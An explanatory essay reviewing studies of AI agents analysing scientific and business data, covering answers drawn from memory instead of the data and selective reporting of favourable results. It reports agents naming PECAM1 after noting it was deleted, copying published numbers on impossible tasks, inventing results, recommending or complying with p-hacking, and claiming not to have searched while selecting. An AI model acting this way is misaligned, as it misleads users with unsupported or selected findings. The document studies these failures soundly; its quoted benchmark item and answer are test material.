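In conversation, people accept most of what a question assumes. If a colleague asks for help because her car has broken down, nobody asks her to prove that she has a car. The philosopher David Lewis described this habit in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), and Madiraju cites it to explain why accepting the $3 price could be cooperative. Models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the same habit.

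The habit of accepting what a question assumes is reasonable for a stated price that nothing contradicts, but not when a manager asks why sales fell and the chart shows a rise. A helpful colleague who could see the chart would point out the rise. The habit might still explain the error if the model assumes that the manager knows something the chart leaves out, such as a later correction to the figures.

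If models accept premises only out of habit, an explicit instruction should change their behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a large effect when they told models that they could answer "unanswerable", much like the effect of allowing "random" for number series. On another set of chart questions, none of which had an answer, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rose from 1.4% to 76.0%, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 18.0% to 56.6%.

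As in the drug experiment, a model could have scored perfectly by giving the same answer every time. The smaller model did worse than the larger one without the instruction and better with it, so it may have been abstaining indiscriminately. The result shows that the models would abstain when told they could, but not that they had recognised which questions warranted abstaining.

In one of Madiraju's experiments, Gemma-4-E2B had to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before it replied. Its correct rejections of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%. This is evidence against the idea that the model spotted the contradictions but kept quiet out of politeness, because permission to reject them should then have helped. But the experiment used only one prompt and one small model, and the extra task of labelling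 may have confused the model.

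## Answers from prior knowledge instead of the data

A model can also explain a real change correctly without using the data. Suppose a company's accounts show a jump in revenue, and a model attributes it to the company buying a rival that year. The purchase may have happened and may even have caused the jump. But if the accounts don't mention it, the explanation probably came from the model's training, and the model might have given the same one whatever the accounts showed.

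Such an answer can be useful, but it gives no reason to trust the model on data it has never read about, such as the sign-ups in Region 14. It lacks what Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, call evidence grounding. A grounded answer changes when someone removes or reverses the evidence for it, and stays the same when the evidence is intact. Zhang and Li tested for this by editing the data.

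### Three edits to a data file

The main test uses multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a set of problems based on published single-cell studies. These studies measure how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. Each question comes with the study's data files, and an AI agent writes and runs code to analyze them before it answers.

Only 22 of the 193 questions could be settled by one calculation on the supplied data. The data did not support the benchmark's answer to four of those, which left 18. For each of the 18, Zhang and Li chose in advance a statistic that picks out the answer the data support. For example, if the question is which gene marks a certain type of cell, the statistic is a gene's average activity in those cells minus its average in all other cells, and the supported answer is the gene with the largest difference.

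They then made three edited versions of each question's files:

- Evidence preserved: they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. The data support the same answer as before.
- Evidence withdrawn: they deleted what the answer depends on, such as the gene in question. The data no longer establish any answer.
- Evidence reversed: they swapped the values of two genes, for example, so that the data support a different option.

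They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also cleaned up the files, because an agent in an early trial had discovered a swap from a file name left in a header.

Each agent worked on every version separately, with the same instructions. Invariance is how often an agent's answer on the preserved data matches its answer on the original. Responsiveness after a withdrawal is how often the agent changes its answer or says that the data do not support one. Responsiveness after a reversal is how often it gives the newly supported answer.

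Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) combines these with ordinary accuracy. Let a(E), a(W) and a(R) be the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, c the correct answer on the original data, and c′ the answer that the reversed data support. Then

EGA = P[a(E) = c, and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent says the data support no answer), and a(R) = c′]

An agent can know the answer from training and still score 100%, provided that its answers follow the edits.

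### The deleted gene

One question asks which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". Endothelial cells line blood vessels. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The data support PECAM1, which is also the textbook answer.

For the withdrawn version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the file. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 looked for the gene and wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks. For the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which made PAX7 look like the endothelial gene, but Opus still answered PECAM1.

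In all, six agents made 16 runs on each version of this question:

| Agent | Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but said the data could not decide | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 (two agents) and GPT-5.6-Sol | 10 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

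All 16 runs answered correctly on the original data, but evidence-grounded accuracy is only 3 out of 16 because only Haiku's runs responded to both edits. The two Terra runs that switched to PAX7 are consistent with elimination, since an agent can find that three genes do not mark endothelial cells and choose the fourth without measuring it. The other eleven runs are consistent with recall from prior knowledge.

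Those eleven runs are less clearly mistakes. The question is which gene the original study used, and editing a file does not change that. Elimination is also a sound inference from data if one of the four options must be right. But the case shows that full marks on this question are not evidence that an agent can find a marker gene in data.

### What a single run cannot show

On the original file, Opus worked like a careful analyst. Zhang and Li prove that nobody, not even an expert who reads every line of Opus's code, can be certain from such a run whether the answer came from the data.

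For any run on the original data, we can imagine two agents that would produce it exactly, with the same code, outputs and answer, and differ only in what they would do with the swapped file. The agent that would switch to PAX7 has a grounded answer on the original data, while the one that would stay with PECAM1 does not. A grader who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same verdict, so the verdict is wrong for one of them.

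The proof shows that a single run can't settle the question, though the run may still provide evidence. A grader might reasonably think one kind of agent is more common than the other, but to find out how common each kind is, someone has to change the data and rerun the agent.

A simpler check is to ask the question without any data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 118 published scientific formulas in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, because a remembered formula can look just like one inferred from measurements. Opus 5.5 reproduced 44.1% of the formulas when given only a description of the input and output variables.

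Sometimes the question contains the answer. On 20 biology tasks in *GenoMAS* (2025), a model that did no analysis scored about 70 on nine tasks by repeating information from the question, and about 1.5 on the other eleven.

Testing a model without the data can show that it could have answered from memory, but not that it did so when it had the data. A good analyst who knows the textbook answer may still check it against the data.

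### How often answers followed the data

Zhang and Li tested five models. The Claude models ran in the coding agent Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, with three runs per question. Sonnet also ran once per question in Biomni, an agent built for biomedical research.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
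| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 in Biomni | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

Access to the data raised the average accuracy of the three models in Claude Code by only 12 percentage points, from 83% to 95%. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Random variation does not explain the gap, because answers on the preserved data matched those on the original data 98% of the time, the same rate as between two runs on the original data.

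After a withdrawal, these agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In 35% of these runs, they stated that the data could not answer the question, but in 84% of those they gave the original answer anyway. One question was about genes that become more active in deep tooth decay. When the researchers removed the data for all cells from deeply decayed teeth, Opus, GPT-5.6-Sol and Sonnet each noted that the cells were missing. Each still named the gene VCAM1 because of its known function, giving a plausible mechanism for a difference that the data could not show.

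Readers who count elimination as using the data will find 41% too harsh. A more lenient measure is the share of runs in which the agents followed reversed evidence, which was 61%. In another 30% of runs, the agents kept the original answer.

Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. But that ranking could be due to chance, and part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't say that anything was missing. If only an explicit statement counts as a response to missing evidence, every agent scores between 17% and 28%. All of these rates are rough because there were only 18 questions. Opus, for example, followed reversed data 59% of the time, with a 95% interval of 39% to 80%.

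### Prior knowledge competing with data

An agent may fail to follow the data because it can't analyse them or because its prior knowledge overrides them. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations in an earlier experiment that used stories instead of datasets. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, they gave GPT-4o short texts describing chains of causes and asked whether one event led to another. When the texts used sentences from real web pages, the model was right 90.9% of the time if the text agreed with its prior knowledge and 52.1% if it did not. In one unexpected chain, stream bank erosion led to higher prices.

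GPT-4o could follow the unexpected texts. When it first listed every causal link in the text and the researchers read the answer off that list, accuracy on the conflicting cases was 93.2%. In tests with invented stories, the benefit disappeared when the model was given both the list and the story to answer from. A year later, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models still often relied on stored knowledge and that simple further training did little to help.

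Zhang and Li separated the two explanations by replacing every gene name in ten questions and their files with a meaningless code, such as G21386. The measurements stayed the same, so an agent could do the same analysis but could not recall the answer.

| Claude agents on ten gene questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
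| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

When names were hidden, accuracy without data fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents could therefore already do the analysis. They now nearly always followed the reversed evidence, and the GPT agents changed in the same way. Hiding names also removes other clues about what the data mean, so Zhang and Li call competition from prior knowledge an important explanation rather than the only one.

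Another of their comparisons fits this explanation less well. Agents followed the reversed data in 62% of runs where they had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the rest. If knowing the answer makes an agent ignore the data, the first figure should be lower than the second. But this compares different questions, and only three of the 18 were hard to answer without data. The experiment with hidden names is the better test because it compares each question with itself.

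Four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a test of statistical reasoning in genetics, provide another check. Their data are synthetic, so there is no published result to remember. Opus passed only 42% of runs, Sonnet 17% and Haiku none. But when the researchers reversed the data, the Claude agents' answers changed in the right way 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on unchanged data agreed (47%).

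In one of these problems, Opus had to estimate the difference between two groups of samples. The true value was 2.40, and Opus answered 1.87. When the researchers swapped the groups, the true value became −2.40 and Opus answered −1.87. Both estimates were too far off to pass, but the sign changed when the groups were swapped, so the answer clearly came from the data. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer is based on the data.

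### Letting the agent decline

Some of the failures come from the benchmark's format, because an agent that has to choose one of four genes can't answer that the evidence is missing. Zhang and Li therefore added a fifth option, that the data were insufficient.

When given an extra option to decline to answer, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never on intact data. Credit for the original answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. Accuracy on intact data was 97% with the extra option, so the agents were not declining indiscriminately.

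The option to decline made less difference when the data were reversed, where credit for the original answer fell from 30% to 21%. This is expected, because the reversed data do support an answer, so declining is not the right response.

The benchmark also penalizes answers grounded in the data, because it counts the original answer as correct whatever the edited data show. A run that follows reversed evidence therefore scores zero. Opus 5.5 judged the runs as well, reading the agents' work with the official answer in hand, and it also usually ranked the runs that had ignored the evidence higher. When told that matching the official answer was not enough, it ranked the run that followed the evidence higher 83% of the time, counting ties as half. This does not contradict the proof, because the judge was reading runs on edited data, where an agent's work can show that it relied on memory.

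### When prior knowledge should win

Scientists also use prior knowledge, and they are right to distrust a file that contradicts a well-established fact. One of Zhang and Li's own cases supports this objection. They moved the values for the rhodopsin gene, which encodes the light-sensitive pigment of rod cells, from rods to cones, then asked which cells in the retina express it. Sonnet found an average of about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, suspected that the column was mislabelled, and answered rods "from known biology".

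Sonnet was right about the retina and that something was wrong with the file. It also said that its answer did not come from the data. The run still counts as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy.

Zhang and Li accept that treating a surprising measurement as an error can be good practice, but they argue that this does not describe most of the runs. Most agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and those that did object doubted only the evidence against the expected answer. Agents followed 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more than they followed other reversals.

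The first part of the reply is the most convincing, because an analyst who rejects data should say so. But the agents did give some sign of doubt. They claimed full support from the data in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the reversal.

The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from seven questions, two of which allow a second valid analysis that might not support the new answer. Without those two, the rate is 80%, compared with 58% for the eleven questions about genes. Five questions are too few to prove much, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if the objection were right. Hiding the names does not answer the objection either, because an agent that doesn't know which gene is PECAM1 has no established fact to defend.

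How far to trust the data depends on two quantities, which Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, sets out using Bayes' theorem:

log [P(new | D) / P(old | D)] = log [P(D | new) / P(D | old)] + log [P(new) / P(old)]

Here D is the data, "old" is the familiar account, and "new" is a rival. The new account ends up more probable only if its advantage in predicting the data (the first term on the right) outweighs the familiar account's higher prior probability (the second).

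The chance of an error in the file limits how strongly the data can favour the new account over the familiar one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone swapped two columns. The swapped pattern then has a probability of about 1% even if the familiar account is true, so the data can favour the new account by a factor of about 100 at most, however many cells the file contains. If the familiar account started out 1,000 times more likely, a factor of 100 still leaves it 10 times more likely, but if it started out only 10 times more likely, the same factor makes the new account 10 times more likely.

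The objection therefore holds for rhodopsin and PECAM1, where the question is about biology in general and a great deal of earlier research outweighs one file. Even then, the agent should report the conflict so that someone can fix the file. But the objection fails when the question is about the particular case in the data. For example, a shop owner who has raised prices might check the records to see whether the shop is an exception to the rule that higher prices usually reduce sales. If the records show that sales rose, a model should not rely on the rule and report that they fell.

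Models can combine prior knowledge and data sensibly, at least when they predict numbers. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 20 scientific datasets, with and without variable names. It measured accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The names raised the median R² by 0.343 when models had five examples to learn from, but by only 0.04 when they had 100. With names and no examples, the median was −0.335, so prior knowledge alone was worse than predicting the average.

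In a separate test, Ma and colleagues gave the models examples that contradicted the names. In four of the five models, the names had less influence as these examples accumulated, much as Bayes' theorem would predict. But the models differed widely in how much weight they gave the names. On a problem about soil strength, the predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them. They warn that a model with strong priors may discount new observations.

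An agent can also find the unfamiliar answer and then reject it. Chauhan simulated worlds with slightly altered laws of physics. In one, air resistance grew with speed to the power of 1.6 instead of in direct proportion to speed. One agent calculated a power of about 1.54 but reported the familiar law because it was simpler. The familiar law still predicted new data well enough to pass the test, so the test did not reveal the mistake.

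Agents recovered an unfamiliar, altered law of gravity in four of five runs. Chauhan had results for only 22 of 60 planned runs, and only two of the 22 used familiar laws, so the study does not show that familiarity caused the errors.

### Questions that memory cannot answer

If prior knowledge competes with data, agents should follow the data more closely when they have little prior knowledge. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. It contains 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories, in which one agent designs experiments and a second agent returns results based on those records. Opus 5.5 could recall none of the laboratories' conclusions and could work out only two of the answers without data.

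Wan and Zhu then changed the true cause behind some of the results but kept the background given to the agent the same. In eight of the ten cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion followed the change. This is a small sample, and following the data was not enough for the agents to do science well. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 45 out of 100. When Opus scored zero on a task that required experiments, the most common reason was that it had accepted a mechanism without testing it against an alternative.

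An agent can also give an answer that follows the evidence but an explanation that doesn't. In *Position* (2026), researchers falsely told an agent that electrons score higher on a certain timing measure. The agent checked the data and rejected the claim, but then chose a different measure and defended it with three statements that its own tables contradicted. Evidence-grounded accuracy would not detect these contradictions because it tests only the final answer.

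### True statements that the data do not support

People also ask models to explore a dataset without giving them a question, so there is no official answer to compare with an edited version. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of work in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, using a test called DDR-Bench. It contains hospital records, American companies' financial statements, and the GLOBEM measurements of students' activity and sleep. Each model decided what to look for and when to stop.

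The researchers sampled 1,850 of the findings that ten models reported. They compared each finding with everything the model had seen, including its database query results, and counted those that were correct but could not be inferred from that material. Averaged over the three datasets, the rate ranged from 0.61% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.69% for Qwen3-Next, with GPT-5.2 at 0.95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 4.08%. The sample averages about 62 findings per model and dataset, so one or two findings can noticeably change a model's rate.

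These rates are far lower than Zhang and Li's results might suggest, but the two studies measure different things. DDR-Bench does not count a remembered finding if the data also happen to support it, or an unsupported finding if it is false. The models also had instructions to report only patterns they could see in the data.

With the financial statements, models often attributed a change in the figures to a real event, such as an acquisition, that the data did not mention. With the hospital records, some database queries returned only part of a patient's medication list, and models filled in the rest with drugs that doctors usually prescribe for the patient's condition. The count includes only the cases where the patient had received the drug. If a doctor had avoided the usual drug, perhaps because of an allergy, the same guess would put a false entry in the summary.

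## Explanations fitted to a selected result

An explanation can mislead even when every number in it comes from the data and every calculation is correct. This happens when someone picks one result out of many and explains it without mentioning the rest.

Suppose an online shop shows a new page layout to half its customers for four weeks. An analyst can compare orders or revenue, keep or leave out a week with a public holiday, and look at all customers, only new ones or only returning ones. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 analyses, and a reasonable person could defend any of them. Researchers call this freedom to choose analytic flexibility.

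Suppose the only significant gain is in orders from new customers, with the holiday week left out. The analyst reports that gain and explains it by saying that returning customers were used to the old layout. The figure is right and the explanation sounds sensible, but a reader who never hears about the other eleven analyses will find both much more convincing than they should.

### How selection happens

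P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant p-value, then reporting that one. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed that it can produce even an absurd result. They had students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and reported that those who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.04).

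A song can't change anyone's date of birth, so the reported effect was false even though the p-value came from a standard test. The researchers had measured many other things about the students, left out a third group who heard a different song, and adjusted for the age of the students' fathers. Without that adjustment, the difference was not significant. In simulations with no real effect, combining four common choices of this kind raised the false positive rate from 5% to 61%.

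In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr described a related practice he called HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. A researcher sees a result, thinks of a hypothesis that would explain it, and writes as if the hypothesis had come first. The data and the test stay the same, but readers will think the result could have contradicted the hypothesis, when the researcher chose the hypothesis because it fitted the result.

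Researchers can also select a result without searching for one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagined a psychologist who studies whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths problem when it is about health care rather than the military. The psychologist can say that men are more ideological if the difference appears only among men, or that women are more sensitive to context if it appears only among women. The psychologist may run a single test and sincerely believe that the theory required it, but different data would have led to a different test and explanation.

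Gunsilius and colleagues point out that an AI agent's p-value can be invalid if the agent used the same data to choose the analysis and to test the hypothesis, even if it describes the analysis accurately and carries it out correctly.

A result can support a theory even if it was known before the theory was proposed. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, but the shift was still strong evidence for general relativity when Einstein explained it in 1915. His theory gave the right figure without any adjustment to fit Mercury, and would have given the same figure if astronomers had measured a different one. The psychologist, however, had a theory ready for either result. An explanation gives us no extra reason to believe a result if the person offering it could have explained any other, and this is a problem for language models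 too because they can explain almost any result.

### Twenty attempts

Suppose 10% of the defensible analyses of a dataset support a claim, and someone runs twenty of them, choosing each at random. The probability that at least one supports the claim is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

In the Region 14 problem, the manager knew there were twenty sets of figures. This case is similar, but there is only one set of figures, and a reader can't correct for the number of analyses a person might have tried because nobody knows that number.

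The 88% figure assumes independent choices. Twenty runs of one model may repeat the same choices and be less likely to find a supporting analysis, while an analyst who learns from each attempt may find one sooner. The calculation also doesn't show that the claim is false, since the 10% of analyses that support it might be the best ones.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) report in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that an agent completed an analysis in about 15 minutes for $1.68, fitting 100 statistical models and choosing one to report. At that rate, twenty analyses, which used to take a person a long time, would cost about $34.

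### Thousands of analyses of the same data

For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu gave AI analysts three datasets, each with a hypothesis to test:

- Soccer: referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.
- Programming: AI assistance makes programmers take longer over coding tasks.
- Television: among people who watch more TV news, political ideology and positions on policy are more closely linked.

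They also fixed the quantity to estimate, so that analysts could not disagree just because they were measuring different things. In the soccer dataset, that quantity was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. The analysts made all the other choices themselves.

The analysts ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each analyst had one of five sets of instructions, or personas. Sonnet 4.5 then audited every run, using the full record of the analyst's work. The researchers added this audit because some analysts in early trials had invented results, and others had recalled the published findings about soccer instead of analysing the data.

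| Persona | What the instructions added | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | You suspect the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | You are convinced the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, with support as the main goal and no mention of this in the report | 57% |

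Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed, but even these produced conflicting results from identical data. On television news, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many variables to adjust for, how to calculate the margin of error and whether to combine survey years.

Analysts with the strong confirmation-seeking persona judged the television hypothesis supported 34 percentage points more often than those with the negative persona. For programming, the gap was 66 points. The audit removed more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

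The runs that passed had better scrutiny than most analyses get, because the auditor had the code and the intermediate results, while an ordinary reader has only the report. But the auditor may have made mistakes. Bertran and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how to evaluate such auditors, and Sonnet judged its own analyses as well as those of the other models. Only 18% of Sonnet's runs failed, the lowest share of the four models, which could reflect better analyses or leniency toward its own work.

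The confirmation-seeking prompts were also extreme. They told the analyst to use one-sided tests, not correct for multiple comparisons, and present the most supportive analysis as the main one. The strongest version added that the user did not care how the analyst did it. Few managers would write that, so the gaps of 34 to 66 points show how far instructions can move the verdict rather than their usual effect.

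Human analysts also disagreed about the soccer data, which Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) originally gave to 29 teams of researchers. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine did not. The teams' estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from slightly lower than light-skinned players' odds to almost three times as high.

Such projects take months or years to organise, and the human teams bring their own beliefs and training, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference between them. Bertran and colleagues could change only the persona, so they can attribute the gaps in support to the instructions.

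### Beliefs and instructions

The negative and positive personas stated opposite beliefs, but neither told the analyst to search for support. The difference between them was small compared with the effect of the confirmation-seeking prompts. Similarly, Silberzahn and colleagues found only a weak association between what their human analysts believed beforehand and what they found.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* reports a similar result on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When the prompt gave the agents a belief that it does, the number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Chance could explain both changes. An instruction to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis raised the number from 2 to 18 for Claude Code, but only from 3 to 5 for Codex.

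Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts without a rule for what would count as support. With the neutral prompt, it set such a rule in 11 of 20 plans, for example requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. When instructed to select, it set one in only 8 of 20, and in at least 10 of the other 12 runs it concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

In one run, Claude Code committed to a standard of proof only after 16 of its 18 main estimates had come out in the expected direction. This is like HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), except that the agent chose its standard of proof, rather than its hypothesis, after seeing the results.

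Miao, Pritchard and Zou found that a belief alone can affect an agent's analysis a good deal. They gave agents one of two opposing beliefs about each of four questions, including the one about immigration and whether coffee affects health. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, then chose one to report.

AI agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, while those with an anti-immigration belief tended to report that it reduces support. Their estimates differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When the estimates are expressed as the number of standard errors from zero, the agents' gap is nearly nine times the human one.

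The two groups of agents started with almost identical estimates. Their estimates diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. Their notes show how this could happen. When a simple model linked immigration with slightly lower support, an anti-immigration agent recorded the result as evidence that immigration reduces support. A pro-immigration agent attributed a nearly identical result to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them.

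Both interpretations are defensible, and adjusting for differences between countries may well be the better choice. But the agents decided whether to keep looking based on explanations they had not yet tested. A smaller gap of 0.008 appeared even when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes, so any reasons the agents gave for those results could not have described a real effect.

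The two immigration studies used the same series of surveys, yet a stated belief mattered in only one. One likely reason is that *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* averaged all the estimates from each run, while Miao, Pritchard and Zou compared the single estimate each agent had picked from 100. Their study also compared two opposite beliefs, rather than one belief with none, and used a different Claude model. A belief may matter most when an agent searches widely and reports one result, but neither study tested this directly.

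A reader would have had trouble spotting the problem. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. The reviewers saw only a summary of each final analysis, much like a reader of a published paper. But the experts often disagreed, so a pass is not strong evidence that an analysis was sound.

### When the user wants a significant result

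In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues had both agents reanalyse data from published political science papers that had found little or no effect. Under ordinary prompts, their estimates stayed close to the published ones. The agents refused when openly asked to p-hack, but complied when the prompt described the same practice as a way of reporting uncertainty.

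The estimates grew most in studies without random assignment, where analysts have more choices to make. The refusals seem to have depended on how the researchers described the task rather than on what the agents would have to do.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes similar requests at Meta. Staff there can ask an AI agent about the company's A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. One request was "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" A four-week test contains 22 overlapping 7-day periods.

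Another user told the agent that the result would be significant without a certain date, and asked for valid reasons to remove that date. The agent occasionally complied with requests like these. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended p-hacking, such as leaving out days with unfavourable results. Daley and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

Meta designed the agent to prevent invented numbers. The model chooses which procedures to run, but fixed code computes every figure, and the software rejects a formal report if any table or chart does not come from that code. This doesn't prevent selection, because the code will correctly compute a result for whichever days remain. If the agent finds a reason to drop the date, the reason may be true, but nobody would have looked for it if that day's figures had been good.

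Daley and colleagues also point out that analysts' time used to limit such searches, but another comparison now takes seconds. Meta has started to audit the agent's sessions for these searches.

Agents can also drift towards an expected result when nobody asks them to. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex could reproduce published results from the original data and code. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because something was missing. The agents recognised this every time when they had only the files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code recognised it 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%. When they failed to recognise it, they tended to copy the published number.

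Other agents do not select results for being favourable, at least in some settings. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for the most statistically compelling result in a well-known dataset on minimum wages, then reran them on parts of the data. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose the same analysis when it looked statistically favourable as when it did not. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis, whether or not it looked favourable.

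On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when its result was significant. Agents sometimes selected strongly while claiming they had not, so an agent's claim that it did not search is poor evidence that it didn't. Some agents also corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, but this did not solve the problem because they had used the data to decide which comparisons to count.

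### Three theories for each predictor

Once someone has selected a result, a language model can write a theory to go with it. Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov demonstrated this in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025) with signals that predict stock returns. A signal is a number computed from a company's accounts, such as inventory growth. It predicts returns if shares in companies with high values of the signal later do better or worse than shares in companies with low values.

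Novy-Marx and Velikov computed more than 30,000 signals and kept 96 that passed a demanding series of tests. They then had language models write three complete papers about each signal, 288 in all. The three papers on each signal named it and gave different theoretical explanations for why it should predict returns. They cited earlier research in support, some of which does not exist. Novy-Marx and Velikov presented the project partly as a warning that models could enable HARKing on an industrial scale.

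Some of the 96 patterns may well keep predicting returns. If all 30,000 signals were useless, about 1,500 would still pass a single test at the 0.05 level, but these tests were much stricter. They also compared each signal with more than 200 known ones.

There is much less evidence for the theories. The models wrote three for each signal from the same historical returns, so those returns give little reason to prefer any of them. The search tested whether signals predicted returns, not why. To choose between two theories, a researcher would need a case where their predictions differ. For example, if a signal works because investors overlook something in the accounts, the signal should weaken once they notice it. If it works because the companies are riskier, it might not.

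Someone who read only one of the three papers could not know that the model had written other explanations. A researcher who fits explanations to a result by hand has to think of the second theory, and may notice how easily it fits the same result. A model can write the second explanation as quickly as the first, but the user may never ask for it.

### Publishing the whole distribution

AI agents could also make selective reporting easier to expose. Bertran and colleagues suggest that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should also publish the results of many alternative analyses, along with the prompts. Statisticians call such a set a multiverse analysis. They used to have to list the alternatives by hand, but agents can now produce hundreds. A reader learns much more from knowing that 10% of analyses support a claim than from seeing one analysis that supports it.

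Agents can test a published result in the same way. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer project and let them make any choices the team had not written down. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unwritten choices made little difference.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou propose the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents try many analyses. For the human study of immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution, and 1.8% fell in the most extreme 1%.

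If the human teams had chosen their analyses as the agents did, those shares would have been about 5% and 1%. The excess could mean that people selected striking results, but people and agents may also differ in which analyses they consider reasonable. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat an experiment first done with 164 human teams, and the distribution of results differed.

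Researchers also choose the model and its settings. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated a study that used models in place of survey respondents, with 66 defensible combinations of settings. Cummins compared the relationships between answers in the simulated and human data, and the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the settings. A published distribution that covers only one model and one prompt would omit this variation, and someone could also select the model and prompt for the result they give.

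The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, warns against reading such a distribution as a set of probabilities. She had Claude Code reproduce one of her own studies and vary the analysis, and it summarised the results by counting how many were significant. She argues that this count is hard to interpret because the analyses are not a random sample of anything. If 10% of analyses support a claim, that does not mean the claim has a 10% chance of being true. Adding ten near-copies of a favourable analysis would raise the share without adding any evidence.

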